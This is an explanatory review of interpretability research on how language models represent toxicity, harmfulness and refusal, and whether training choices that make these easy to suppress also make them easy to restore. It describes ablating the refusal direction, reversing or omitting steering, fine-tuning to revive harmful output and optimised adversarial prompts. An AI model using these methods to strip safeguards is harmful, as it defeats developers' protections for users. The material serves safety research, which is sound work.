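# Do cleanly represented harmful concepts help attackers as much as defenders?

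## What does it mean for a harmful concept to be cleanly represented?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers usually train a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and acquires facts, skills and habits of speech, some of them harmful. During post-training, the developer adjusts the model so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Whatever the model learns ends up in its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

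Researchers have found that language models represent some concepts in an orderly way. Toxicity or the tendency to refuse, for instance, may correspond to a single direction in a model's activations, or to a small set of its weights. The representation is clean when that direction overlaps little with the directions of other concepts. Developers want clean representations because they make a concept easy to monitor and easy to suppress without breaking much else. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that adding toxic text to the pretraining data made toxicity easier to remove afterwards. But nearly the same operation can strengthen a behaviour, and people other than the developer could use it.

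### Activations and directions

Current language models are almost all transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and every layer updates that list. The list at a given layer and word position is an activation. Layers do not overwrite it; they add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update as

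h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other word positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information already at the current position. The running total is called the residual stream. After twenty layers, it equals the token's starting list of numbers plus everything those layers have added, so layer 20 can still use a signal from layer 5 unless something in between has cancelled it.

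A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers can describe activations geometrically. Their working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. An activation is then roughly a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a practical reason to expect this. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a unit in the next layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction.

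Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is best described by a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. They report good evidence for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. They also warn that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only place where the model represents refusal. A defender who deletes one direction may therefore leave others in place.

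### Superposition and entanglement

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Models appear to need many more concepts than that, and the usual explanation for how they represent them is superposition, in which the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Overlap does little harm when the overlapping features are rarely present together. Large spaces also need less overlap, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

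Concepts whose directions overlap can interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with three concept directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the cosine between any two is −1/2. (The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.) If only one concept is present, with strength 1, reading along its direction correctly gives 1, but reading along each of the other two gives −0.5 even though those concepts are absent, an error called cross-talk. A network that discards negative readings recovers the correct values in this case. But if all three concepts are present equally, their directions sum to zero, and no method of reading can distinguish the result from the activation for no concept at all.

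In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open language models and concluded that all four are in strong superposition, with far more items represented than dimensions and with squared overlaps between representations that shrink in inverse proportion to the model's width. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because units that respond to several unrelated things can arise in other ways.

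Li and colleagues turned overlap into a score for a single concept, its entanglement:

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

Each v is a unit vector, meaning it has length 1, so the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 0 when the concept's direction is perpendicular to every other, and 1 when it lies on the same line as one of them. The score uses the absolute value because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones. If "polite" and "rude" point in opposite directions, for example, moving one also moves the other. From here on, "clean" means having low entanglement.

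Some entanglement is unavoidable when N directions share M dimensions and N is larger than M. The most entangled pair must have a cosine of at least √((N−M)/(M(N−1))) in absolute value, which is called the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. For a very large N, it approaches 1/√M, which is about 0.016 in a model 4,096 dimensions wide. Crowding alone therefore forces very little overlap in a large model, and if toxicity is badly entangled in one, the cause is more likely the training than a lack of dimensions. The bound also applies only to the most entangled pair, so one concept can overlap very little with the rest while others overlap more. In a plane, for example, reducing one direction's overlap with the other two increases the overlap between those two.

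The definition requires the largest cosine with any other concept, but nobody has a full list of a real model's concepts. Li and colleagues could compute the score in a toy model because they had designed its features. For their language models, they instead measured how accurately a simple classifier could pick out toxic text. This is a reasonable proxy, but a classifier can be accurate even when the direction it uses overlaps with other concepts, so claims about cleanliness in large models are mostly weaker than the formula suggests.

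### Finding, reading and changing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at the same layer and position, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful text) − (mean activation on harmless text)

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector, the difference-in-means direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed theirs from 128 requests of each kind. The method is appealing largely because it needs no training. Its weakness is that it captures whatever separates the two sets, which may be more than the researcher intended.

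A linear probe learns the direction instead. It computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is an activation, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The list w plays the part of the concept's direction. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from weapons to employment scams, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. On held-out prompts of the same sort the probes averaged about 90% accuracy. On unfamiliar data the average fell to between 60% and 65%, so a high score on familiar data is thin evidence that a probe has caught harm in general.

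It is easy to read too much into a probe's score, whether it is high or low. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, and decoding a concept from activations supports a claim near the bottom. Showing that the model uses the concept takes an intervention. A low score doesn't show that the concept is absent, either. In one of their examples, two rare features share a single dimension, and a linear probe can account for only half the variation in each, while a probe allowed one simple non-linear step recovers nearly all of it.

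Steering is the basic intervention. While the model runs, someone adds a multiple of a direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. If another concept has direction u, its reading changes from u · h to u · h + α(u · v), so the side effect is α times the cosine between the two directions. With α = 8 and a cosine of 0.5, the other concept shifts by 4. With a cosine of 0.02, it shifts by 0.16. No other concept's reading at that layer can move by more than the size of α times the entanglement of v, though later layers may magnify a small disturbance. A clean direction can therefore be steered hard with small side effects at that layer. The limit is the same for either sign of α, so the side effects are equally low whether someone wants more of the concept or less.

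Directional ablation removes a concept's component altogether:

x′ = x − r(r · x)

The dot product r · x measures how much of the activation x lies along r, and the formula subtracts that part. If x = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, then r · x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and r(r · x) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this from x leaves x′ = (3.2, −2.4). Now r · x′ = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so nothing remains along r.

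Now suppose that a second, harmless concept lies along (1, 0), whose cosine with r is 0.6. The ablation lowers its reading from 5 to 3.2, an unintended loss of more than a third. If the harmless concept had lain along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to r, its reading would have stayed at 4.

Ablation can remove r from the activations at every layer and position each time the model runs, or it can permanently change the weights so that no part of the model can write along r. Arditi and colleagues show that the two methods have exactly the same effect.

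A concept can remain detectable after its direction is ablated. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a fresh probe on what was left, which was again highly accurate. Yet one dominant direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined variation among the 55 original directions in all but one layer. Both results would make sense if harm is represented mainly along one direction, with weaker traces elsewhere. However, the study used only ten harmful prompts per category, and contrasting every category with ordinary safe prompts probably made the 55 directions more similar.

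### Recognising harm, refusing, and producing it

"The harmful concept" can refer to a model's representation that a request is harmful, its representation of the decision to refuse, or the machinery it uses to write the harmful answer. People often treat these as one thing, partly because they go together in a well-behaved model, where harmful requests are the ones it refuses to answer.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished recognition of harm from refusal by studying cases where the two disagree. They compared a model's activations on harmful requests it had accepted and harmless requests it had refused with its activations on ordinary cases. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept was grouped with other harmful requests. A few tokens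 later, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same request was grouped with the accepted ones.

The grouping could also arise if the later position encodes harmfulness too and the model simply misjudged those requests. Checking whether steering causes refusals doesn't rule this out, because adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no, so that judging a request harmful required an agreeable reply. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is the best evidence in the paper, because it shows that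 the two directions have different effects when the experimenter controls both.

They also fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) until the models accepted harmful requests. The internal harmfulness signal barely changed, so a model can stop refusing and still represent what it is doing as harmful.

Later work supports the separation, but its extent depends on the model, the layer and when it is measured. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions at each layer. At the prompt, the two directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, the cosine stayed between about 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. While the model was writing its answer, the Qwen directions were much closer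 together, with a cosine of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 for Llama at the same depth. Across five model families, separation varied at the prompt but was more consistent during the answer. *HARC* also found that some disguised requests raised no harm signal while the model was reading them, but that the signal appeared once it began to write the harmful answer.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traces how moral representation and refusal developed in OLMo-3, a model whose developer, Ai2, publishes checkpoints from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived post-training with one rotation. The refusal direction was mostly new in post-training, with a cosine of only 0.155 to its nearest forerunner. At the point of decision, the cosine between refusing and judging something wrong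 was 0.10. This is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because activations at that position vary along only about fifteen effective dimensions, and unrelated directions there can reach 0.41 by chance. The ablation test is more persuasive, since removing the refusal direction took refusals from 25% to zero while moral judgement stayed about level. The two are still connected, because refusal in this model depended on a narrow signal that the request was harmful.

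The ability to produce harmful content is separate from both recognizing harm and refusing. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights, rather than directions, that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. The models became much worse at writing harmful answers, even when they could not refuse. They could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, although the researchers had to bypass a rise in refusals to see this. Removing the weights behind refusal reduced refusals but left the models able to produce harmful answers.

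Producing harmful content is also different from having harmful knowledge. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability, which suggests that most of the underlying facts and skills had survived. Harmful knowledge here means what a model could use to help someone do damage, whether or not it is willing to, while harmful behaviour is its tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests.

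Cleanliness means something different for each of these. A clean harmfulness signal mainly helps a defender, who can use it to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, and on one Qwen model it caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for this task. A clean refusal direction gives an attacker a convenient target. A defender can delete a compact set of weights for producing harm, but an attacker may then have less to rebuild. Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others, and a single model can be clean in one respect and messy in another. The forum summary of Zhao and colleagues' work, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk while refusal directions are more uniform. This doesn't quite fit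 with the single dominant harm axis that Shah and colleagues describe.

### Who can reach the model, and what it costs them

All of the operations above except plain prompting require access to the model's activations or weights. Four levels of access cover most cases.

- **Prompts only.** The attacker types requests and reads replies. Chua and colleagues define this level as attacks through prompts alone, which may adapt over several turns but never alter the weights, the developer's standing instructions or the training data.
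- **A fine-tuning service.** A customer sends training examples to the provider, who trains a copy of the model on them and runs it. The customer influences the weights without seeing them, and the provider can inspect both the examples and the result.
- **Published weights.** Anyone can download the parameters (the model has "open weights"), and so can read activations, steer, ablate and train further. Arditi and colleagues point out that such a user can also simply leave out the standing instructions that tell a model to behave.
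- **Stolen weights.** A thief has the same technical powers over a model that its developer meant to keep private. Safeguards outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, stay behind with the developer.

Let D be how difficult it is for a defender to suppress a harmful behaviour to an agreed level without losing more than an agreed amount of general ability. Let A be how difficult it is for an attacker with a stated level of access to restore that behaviour afterwards. Difficulty can be measured by the computing time, data and expertise required, and by the damage done to the model. The question is then how much D and A each change between two models that differ only in one training choice, such as adding toxic text or filtering it out.

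D and A are measured in different units, so subtracting one from the other means little, but their proportional changes can be compared. A choice that halves D and leaves A unchanged favours the defender. One that halves D and cuts A to a tenth probably favours the attacker, unless A was already so small that no serious attacker would notice the difference. The starting value of A therefore matters as much as the change. If restoring a behaviour already takes almost no effort, a cleaner representation can help an attacker only a little and may still save the defender real work. But if restoring it takes a lot of effort, the same change could remove most of the protection.

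## Which training choices make harmful behaviour easier to suppress?

Developers usually deal with toxic text by deleting it before pretraining. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on data that varied in age, source and filtering. Stricter toxicity filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at identifying such text, even after fine-tuning on that task. Models identified toxic text best when the researchers removed the least toxic documents instead. The strictest filter, which discarded 39% of one dataset, also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average, although the smaller amount of data may explain that.

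These results describe a trade-off in the pretrained model. Most developers then post-train the model, so they may care less about how toxic it is after pretraining than about how easily they can make it less toxic.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues suspected that filtering toxic training data makes toxicity harder to suppress later, because a concept that rarely appears in the data may end up entangled with more common ones. They first tested this in a toy transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream. Its training data came from three Markov chains, processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The chains used the same four symbols but followed different rules. Each chain had four distinct sequences, giving twelve features in four dimensions. By the Welch bound, the most entangled pair had to have a cosine of at least √(8/(4 × 11)), or about 0.43.

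The researchers made one chain rarer than the other two, varied how rare it was, and trained ten models on each dataset. When the chain was very rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other chains. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the level of the common features, about 0.8. The geometry allows a value as low as 0.43, so training arranged the directions much less well than it could have.

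For the experiment on language models, Li and colleagues used the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added 4chan posts until these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, training two models on each mixture. Fixing the clean text avoids a problem in the earlier filtering study, where stricter filtering also meant less data. However, it made the more toxic mixtures larger, with sizes ranging from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. After equal amounts of training, the models' scores on a general knowledge test still differed little, from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% with 20%.

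They then fitted linear probes to the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Each probe predicted from one head's activations whether a text was toxic. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which is the more useful difference because steering needs only a few good heads. Of the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic words in the clean model and about 11 in the 25% model.

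### What steering achieved and what it cost

Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention to steer 30 attention heads at three strengths. They scored the output from 0 to 100 with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. The prompts came from Toxigen, which contains statements about demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They measured damage to general ability by the model's loss on ordinary web text, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

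| Treatment | Clean: Toxigen | Clean: Real Toxicity Prompts | Clean: loss | 10% toxic: Toxigen | 10% toxic: Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% toxic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
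| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 10% toxic data is more toxic than the model trained on clean data. Weak steering reverses the order, lowering the Toxigen score by about 33 points for the model trained with toxic data and 5 points for the clean model. The loss rises by 0.03 for both models, which means they give the correct next token about 3% less probability on average. Including toxic data in training is therefore a big improvement for a developer who wants to reduce toxicity substantially with little effect on the model's predictions.

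The advantage shrinks with harder steering, at least on Real Toxicity Prompts. Medium steering brings the 10% model to a toxicity score of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, nearly the same trade-off as strong steering of the clean model, which gives 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. Strong steering of the 10% model reduces toxicity further than the clean model can match, but it raises the loss by 0.61, which cuts the average probability of the correct token by nearly half. The gains on Toxigen are larger throughout, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues fitted their probes to Toxigen texts.

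These increases in loss do not fit the entanglement explanation very well. Steering along a cleaner direction should do less collateral damage at a given strength, yet medium and strong steering raised the loss about twice as much in the 10% model as in the clean one. Steering at a given strength did remove more toxicity in the 10% model. The same nominal strength may have been a larger push in one model than in the other, so lower overlap may still have helped, but the table alone does not show that it did.

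### Why the benefit peaks near 10%

The steered model's toxicity falls as the share of 4chan text in the training data rises to 10%, then climbs again, although it stays below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues do not test why. A plausible explanation is that extra toxic text makes the unsteered model more toxic, which leaves more for steering to remove, but also improves the steering direction, with diminishing returns. The toy model showed a similar pattern, with entanglement levelling off once the rare chain was nearly as common as the others. When the direction is about as good as it will get, more toxic text only makes the unsteered model more toxic.

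The probe results cannot confirm this, because they compare only 0% with 25%, and the 25% model is well past the peak. Toxicity detection kept improving as the researchers added toxic text, so the model that was best at recognising toxicity was not the easiest to detoxify. The 10% figure presumably depends on how toxic the added text is and how much toxicity the clean text already contains, and Li and colleagues tell developers to find their own value by experiment.

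### Other treatments and adversarial prompts

Li and colleagues found that toxic training data improved the results of direct preference optimisation (DPO) as well as steering. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.86 on Toxigen and 29.67 on Real Toxicity Prompts. The 10% model scored 27.45 and 13.02, with almost the same loss (2.73 against 2.71). At 15% the scores were 26.88 and 13.19, so the best share for DPO is somewhere between 10% and 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gained much less from the toxic data, improving from 39.27 to 37.62 on Toxigen. The DPO result matters because it extends the benefit to a method that does not require anyone to find a toxicity direction.

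The researchers also ran an automated attack that uses a model's internals to search for prompts that produce harmful answers. On 200 harmful requests, it succeeded 80% of the time against the unsteered clean model and 82% against the unsteered 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. The gap between them is 15 requests, about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Strong steering had also damaged the 10% model more, and a model that writes worse text may fail to produce a harmful answer for that reason alone.

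These results come from one small model size and one kind of harm. Toxic language is a manner of writing, so the results may not carry over to dangerous technical knowledge. The experiments also measure only D, the defender's difficulty. Li and colleagues did not steer their models towards toxicity or fine-tune them on harmful examples, so they did not measure A, the attacker's difficulty. However, anyone who has the weights can leave out the steering, which gives them a model that scores 49.50 on Toxigen, compared with 41.40 for the clean model.

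### Frequency and scale

Independent work supports the idea that frequent exposure produces usable directions. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as countries' capitals. For each kind, they counted how often the two terms appeared together in the training text and tested whether a simple linear map could replace the model's own computation of the answer. The count and the quality of the map had a correlation of 0.82. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, good linear maps consistently appeared once the terms had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, compared with about 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter version. The timing of those occurrences during training made no difference.

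This supports only part of Li and colleagues' account, because a linear representation can still overlap with others and capital cities are very different from toxicity. It also gives a reason to doubt that the benefit they found would persist at larger scale. If a model needs a certain number of examples to form a good direction for a concept, and larger models need fewer, then a large model trained on trillions of tokens might see enough toxic text even after filtering. Li and colleagues' clean models had seen only about 20 billion tokens. This remains a guess, because no published study appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a larger model.

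Exposure to a concept in training is not always enough to make it steerable, because a model can represent a concept long before anyone can steer it. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), She, Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the training of the model CrystalCoder, then tried to steer each one towards six emotions. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already write angrily when asked. Fear became steerable at about the same stage, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and more weakly.

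How well steering works seems to depend on how the model represents the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how directly a concept could be decoded from a given layer using the model's output stage. Across five models, this score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect that steering could achieve. At a middle layer of a small Google Gemma model, a non-linear classifier could detect factual concepts that the linear readout could not detect at all, and steering them there had no effect. Adding toxic training data should therefore make steering more effective only if it changes how the model represents toxicity, and learning more about toxicity doesn't guarantee that change.

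### When less exposure helps

Reducing exposure to toxic training data can also work. The method in *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens push a model towards toxic output, then suppresses their influence during training. It reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with untreated models, and up to threefold compared with DPO and similar methods. Nobody has compared it directly with toxic pretraining followed by steering, as used by Li and colleagues. The two might suit different developers, since *IF-GUIDE* is meant to produce a model that needs less correction, while Li and colleagues' method is meant to produce one that responds better to it.

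Filtering training data can make refusal easier to teach, depending on how the developer filters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on data with either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens removed, then taught each model to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

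Rathi and Radford attribute the apparent conflict between this result and Li and colleagues' to a difference in tasks. A model that has never trained on medical words can learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses words that the model has also seen in harmless text, so unfamiliarity is a poor way to detect it. In support of this explanation, probes on the filtered models could still distinguish medical tokens from others but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Filtering may therefore be enough when a developer wants the model to refuse a whole subject, but it may hinder a developer who wants the model to refuse only part of one.

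### Explaining harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful text and change how it appears. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They gave every model the same kind of safety training, fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's refusals, and then counted how often it complied with harmful requests. The model pretrained on raw web text complied 38.8% of the time. Pretraining on only the safest text raised this to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of mildly harmful text that explained the dangers lowered compliance to 33.6%. Examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and lessons about why certain behaviour is wrong brought it to 20.0%.

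The last step was to mark harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the tag wherever harmful text is likely. SafeBeam, a modified way of generating text, can use those predictions to compare several possible continuations and repeatedly discard the half most likely to lead to the tag. With this addition, compliance fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in later fine-tuning. The association between harmful text and the tag therefore lasted much better when the model had learned it in pretraining.

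Training on harmful text may help for different reasons depending on whether the text comes with an explanation. The 4chan posts had none, while Maini and colleagues' additions teach the model what to do about harm as well as what it looks like. Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that once the training data included enough examples of AI behaving well, filtering out discussion of AI misbehaviour added little, and post-training largely erased the remaining difference.

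### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied only when the same interventions began. They trained each 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the rewritten, refusing and tagged material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model, labelled 100%, trained on safe text throughout. They tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions, which here included some refusals) and after further fine-tuning on mathematics, using both ordinary sampling and SafeBeam to generate text.

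| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised adversarial prompts | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Linear probes trained to separate safe from unsafe text did better when the interventions began earlier. The 0% start with tags gave the cleanest separation.

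Models with cleaner separation were easier to steer but not reliably more robust. SafeBeam depends on the model's ability to tell harmful text from harmless, so it makes sense that it worked best where the separation was cleanest. Ordinary sampling makes no special use of that ability, and with it the models that started later were usually safer. When attackers optimised their prompts against models running SafeBeam, the model with the cleanest separation was less robust than the models that began at 20% or 60%, which is the strongest evidence here against assuming that a clean representation is a safe one.

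Sam and colleagues suggest that safety training has a deeper effect once a model has a firm grasp of language, but they did not test this. Starting earlier also means more safety material in total, which makes the effect of timing hard to separate from that of quantity. Quantity alone cannot explain the results, because more material did not consistently produce a safer model. The probes measure only how well the model recognises harm, which may have little to do with how firmly it refuses. The later fine-tuning used harmless mathematics problems, so the study covers accidental erosion of safety but not deliberate training on harmful examples.

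### Gathering a scattered concept after pretraining

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose concept concentration (COCA), a method for developers who have a finished model and cannot change its pretraining data. They worry that the boundary between harmful and harmless requests in activation space may be curved. If so, no single direction captures the difference, and an intervention that works on familiar requests may fail on disguised ones.

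Their formal argument for this overstates the problem. They present a theorem that removing all information about harm always distorts the activations more than replacing every activation with the same average would, which would make perfect removal hopeless in general. A two-number activation is a counterexample. Suppose the first number is +1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, with the two equally common, and the second number varies independently of harm with a variance of 1. Setting the first number to zero removes all information about harm with an average squared distortion of 1, while replacing both numbers with their averages gives a distortion of 2. The practical worry remains, because a real model may not keep information about harm so separate from everything else.

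COCA aims to make a model's information about harm easier to intervene on. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite the training answers to 10,000 harmful requests. In each new answer, the assistant reasons about the request, names the harmful concepts in it, checks whether they are unsafe and then refuses. The researchers mixed these answers with 60,000 helpful examples and trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using methods that intervene on activations. In theory, having to name the concepts before refusing should gather information about harm into a linear subspace, a small set of directions that a simple intervention can target.

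COCA made the models much harder to trick. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoFiT, which adds learned adjustments to attention heads, replacing ordinary training answers with COCA's reduced the average success rate of six kinds of adversarial prompt from 44.9% to 10.4%. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate fell from 40.0% to 16.9%. The Llama model's average score on mathematics and coding rose slightly, from 43.6% to 44.3%.

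However, other methods achieved similar results. With circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful content, 7.8% of attacks on the Llama model succeeded without COCA and 7.0% with it. Yang and colleagues object that circuit breaking makes models produce nonsense in response to attacks, which is a fair complaint, though more about usability than safety. Training on a different kind of reasoning data, without COCA's explicit list of concepts, lowered the LoFiT figure to 17.1%. Most of the improvement may therefore come from teaching the model to think about a request before answering.

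The evidence that COCA reorganises the model internally is weaker, consisting mainly of plots in which harmful and harmless requests look better separated and a proof about a simplified model. When the researchers replaced the specific concepts with one generic phrase, every kind of attack succeeded more often, so naming the particular harm matters. But a model that has just written that a request involves extortion can act on those words however its activations are arranged. If COCA does gather harm into one small subspace, someone with the weights might be able to remove the safeguard more easily. Yang and colleagues did not test this, as they attacked their models only through prompts.

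## Can the same direction be used to bring the behaviour back?

If subtracting a direction weakens a concept, adding it should strengthen the concept, and anyone who can change the model's activations can do either. A training choice that makes toxicity easier to suppress might therefore make it easier to amplify by the same amount, which would leave the developer no better off relative to an attacker.

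### The symmetry argument

Steering by α along a direction v shifts the reading of any other concept by α times the cosine between v and that concept's direction. Suppose v represents toxicity and overlaps with informality, which a chatbot needs to write naturally. If the cosine is 0.8, a developer who steers by −5 to reduce toxicity also lowers informality by 4, and an attacker who steers by +5 raises it by 4. Informality would change by only 1 in each case if the cosine were 0.2.

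The cosine also limits how far the developer and the attacker can steer. If the model's writing gets worse once informality has moved by more than 2, a cosine of 0.8 allows steering of up to 2.5 either way, and a cosine of 0.2 allows up to 10. Both can therefore steer four times as far in the cleaner model.

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) calls this tension the paradox of linear separability. Its experiments with emotions suggest that a model needs a large activation space to represent abstract concepts linearly, and it warns that people can exploit this linear structure to get around safety training. If so, attackers and defenders will both have more usable directions in larger models.

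Researchers already use the same methods to suppress some behaviours and to elicit others. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) reduced toxicity and induced fear and sadness by steering at only some tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering all of them. For the emotions, they had to steer about 70% of the tokens to keep over 75% of the full effect. The concepts differed as well as the goal, so these results don't show that suppression is easier than amplification. The team acknowledges that someone could reverse their toxicity steering to produce toxic text, but they did not test this.

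The arithmetic gives side effects the same weight for both parties, but they may not matter equally. A developer has to keep the model useful for every customer, whereas someone who wants abusive posts needs only passable text. Low entanglement therefore helps the developer more than this attacker, who would have accepted the side effects anyway. An attacker who wants accurate technical help would care more about damage to the model's general ability.

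Overlap with known directions is also an incomplete guide to side effects. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) studied vectors that steer models on traits such as power-seeking and self-awareness. These vectors can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and earlier work had found that their cosine with the refusal direction predicts how much. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering raised the average success rate of adversarial prompts from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the refusal direction from the steering vector lowered it only to 18.8%, so a vector that doesn't overlap with that direction can still make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Removing a different direction, which Li and Kasneci found by optimisation, lowered the rate to 7.5%.

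### Leaving the steering out

Run-time steering does not change the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without it. This takes no data, training or knowledge of v. A cleaner representation can hardly make this easier, because A, the difficulty of restoring the behaviour, is already close to zero. The symmetry argument matters only if the attacker wants more of the behaviour than the unsteered model shows. If the developer hosts the model, users can neither turn the steering off nor reverse it, because the developer controls α.

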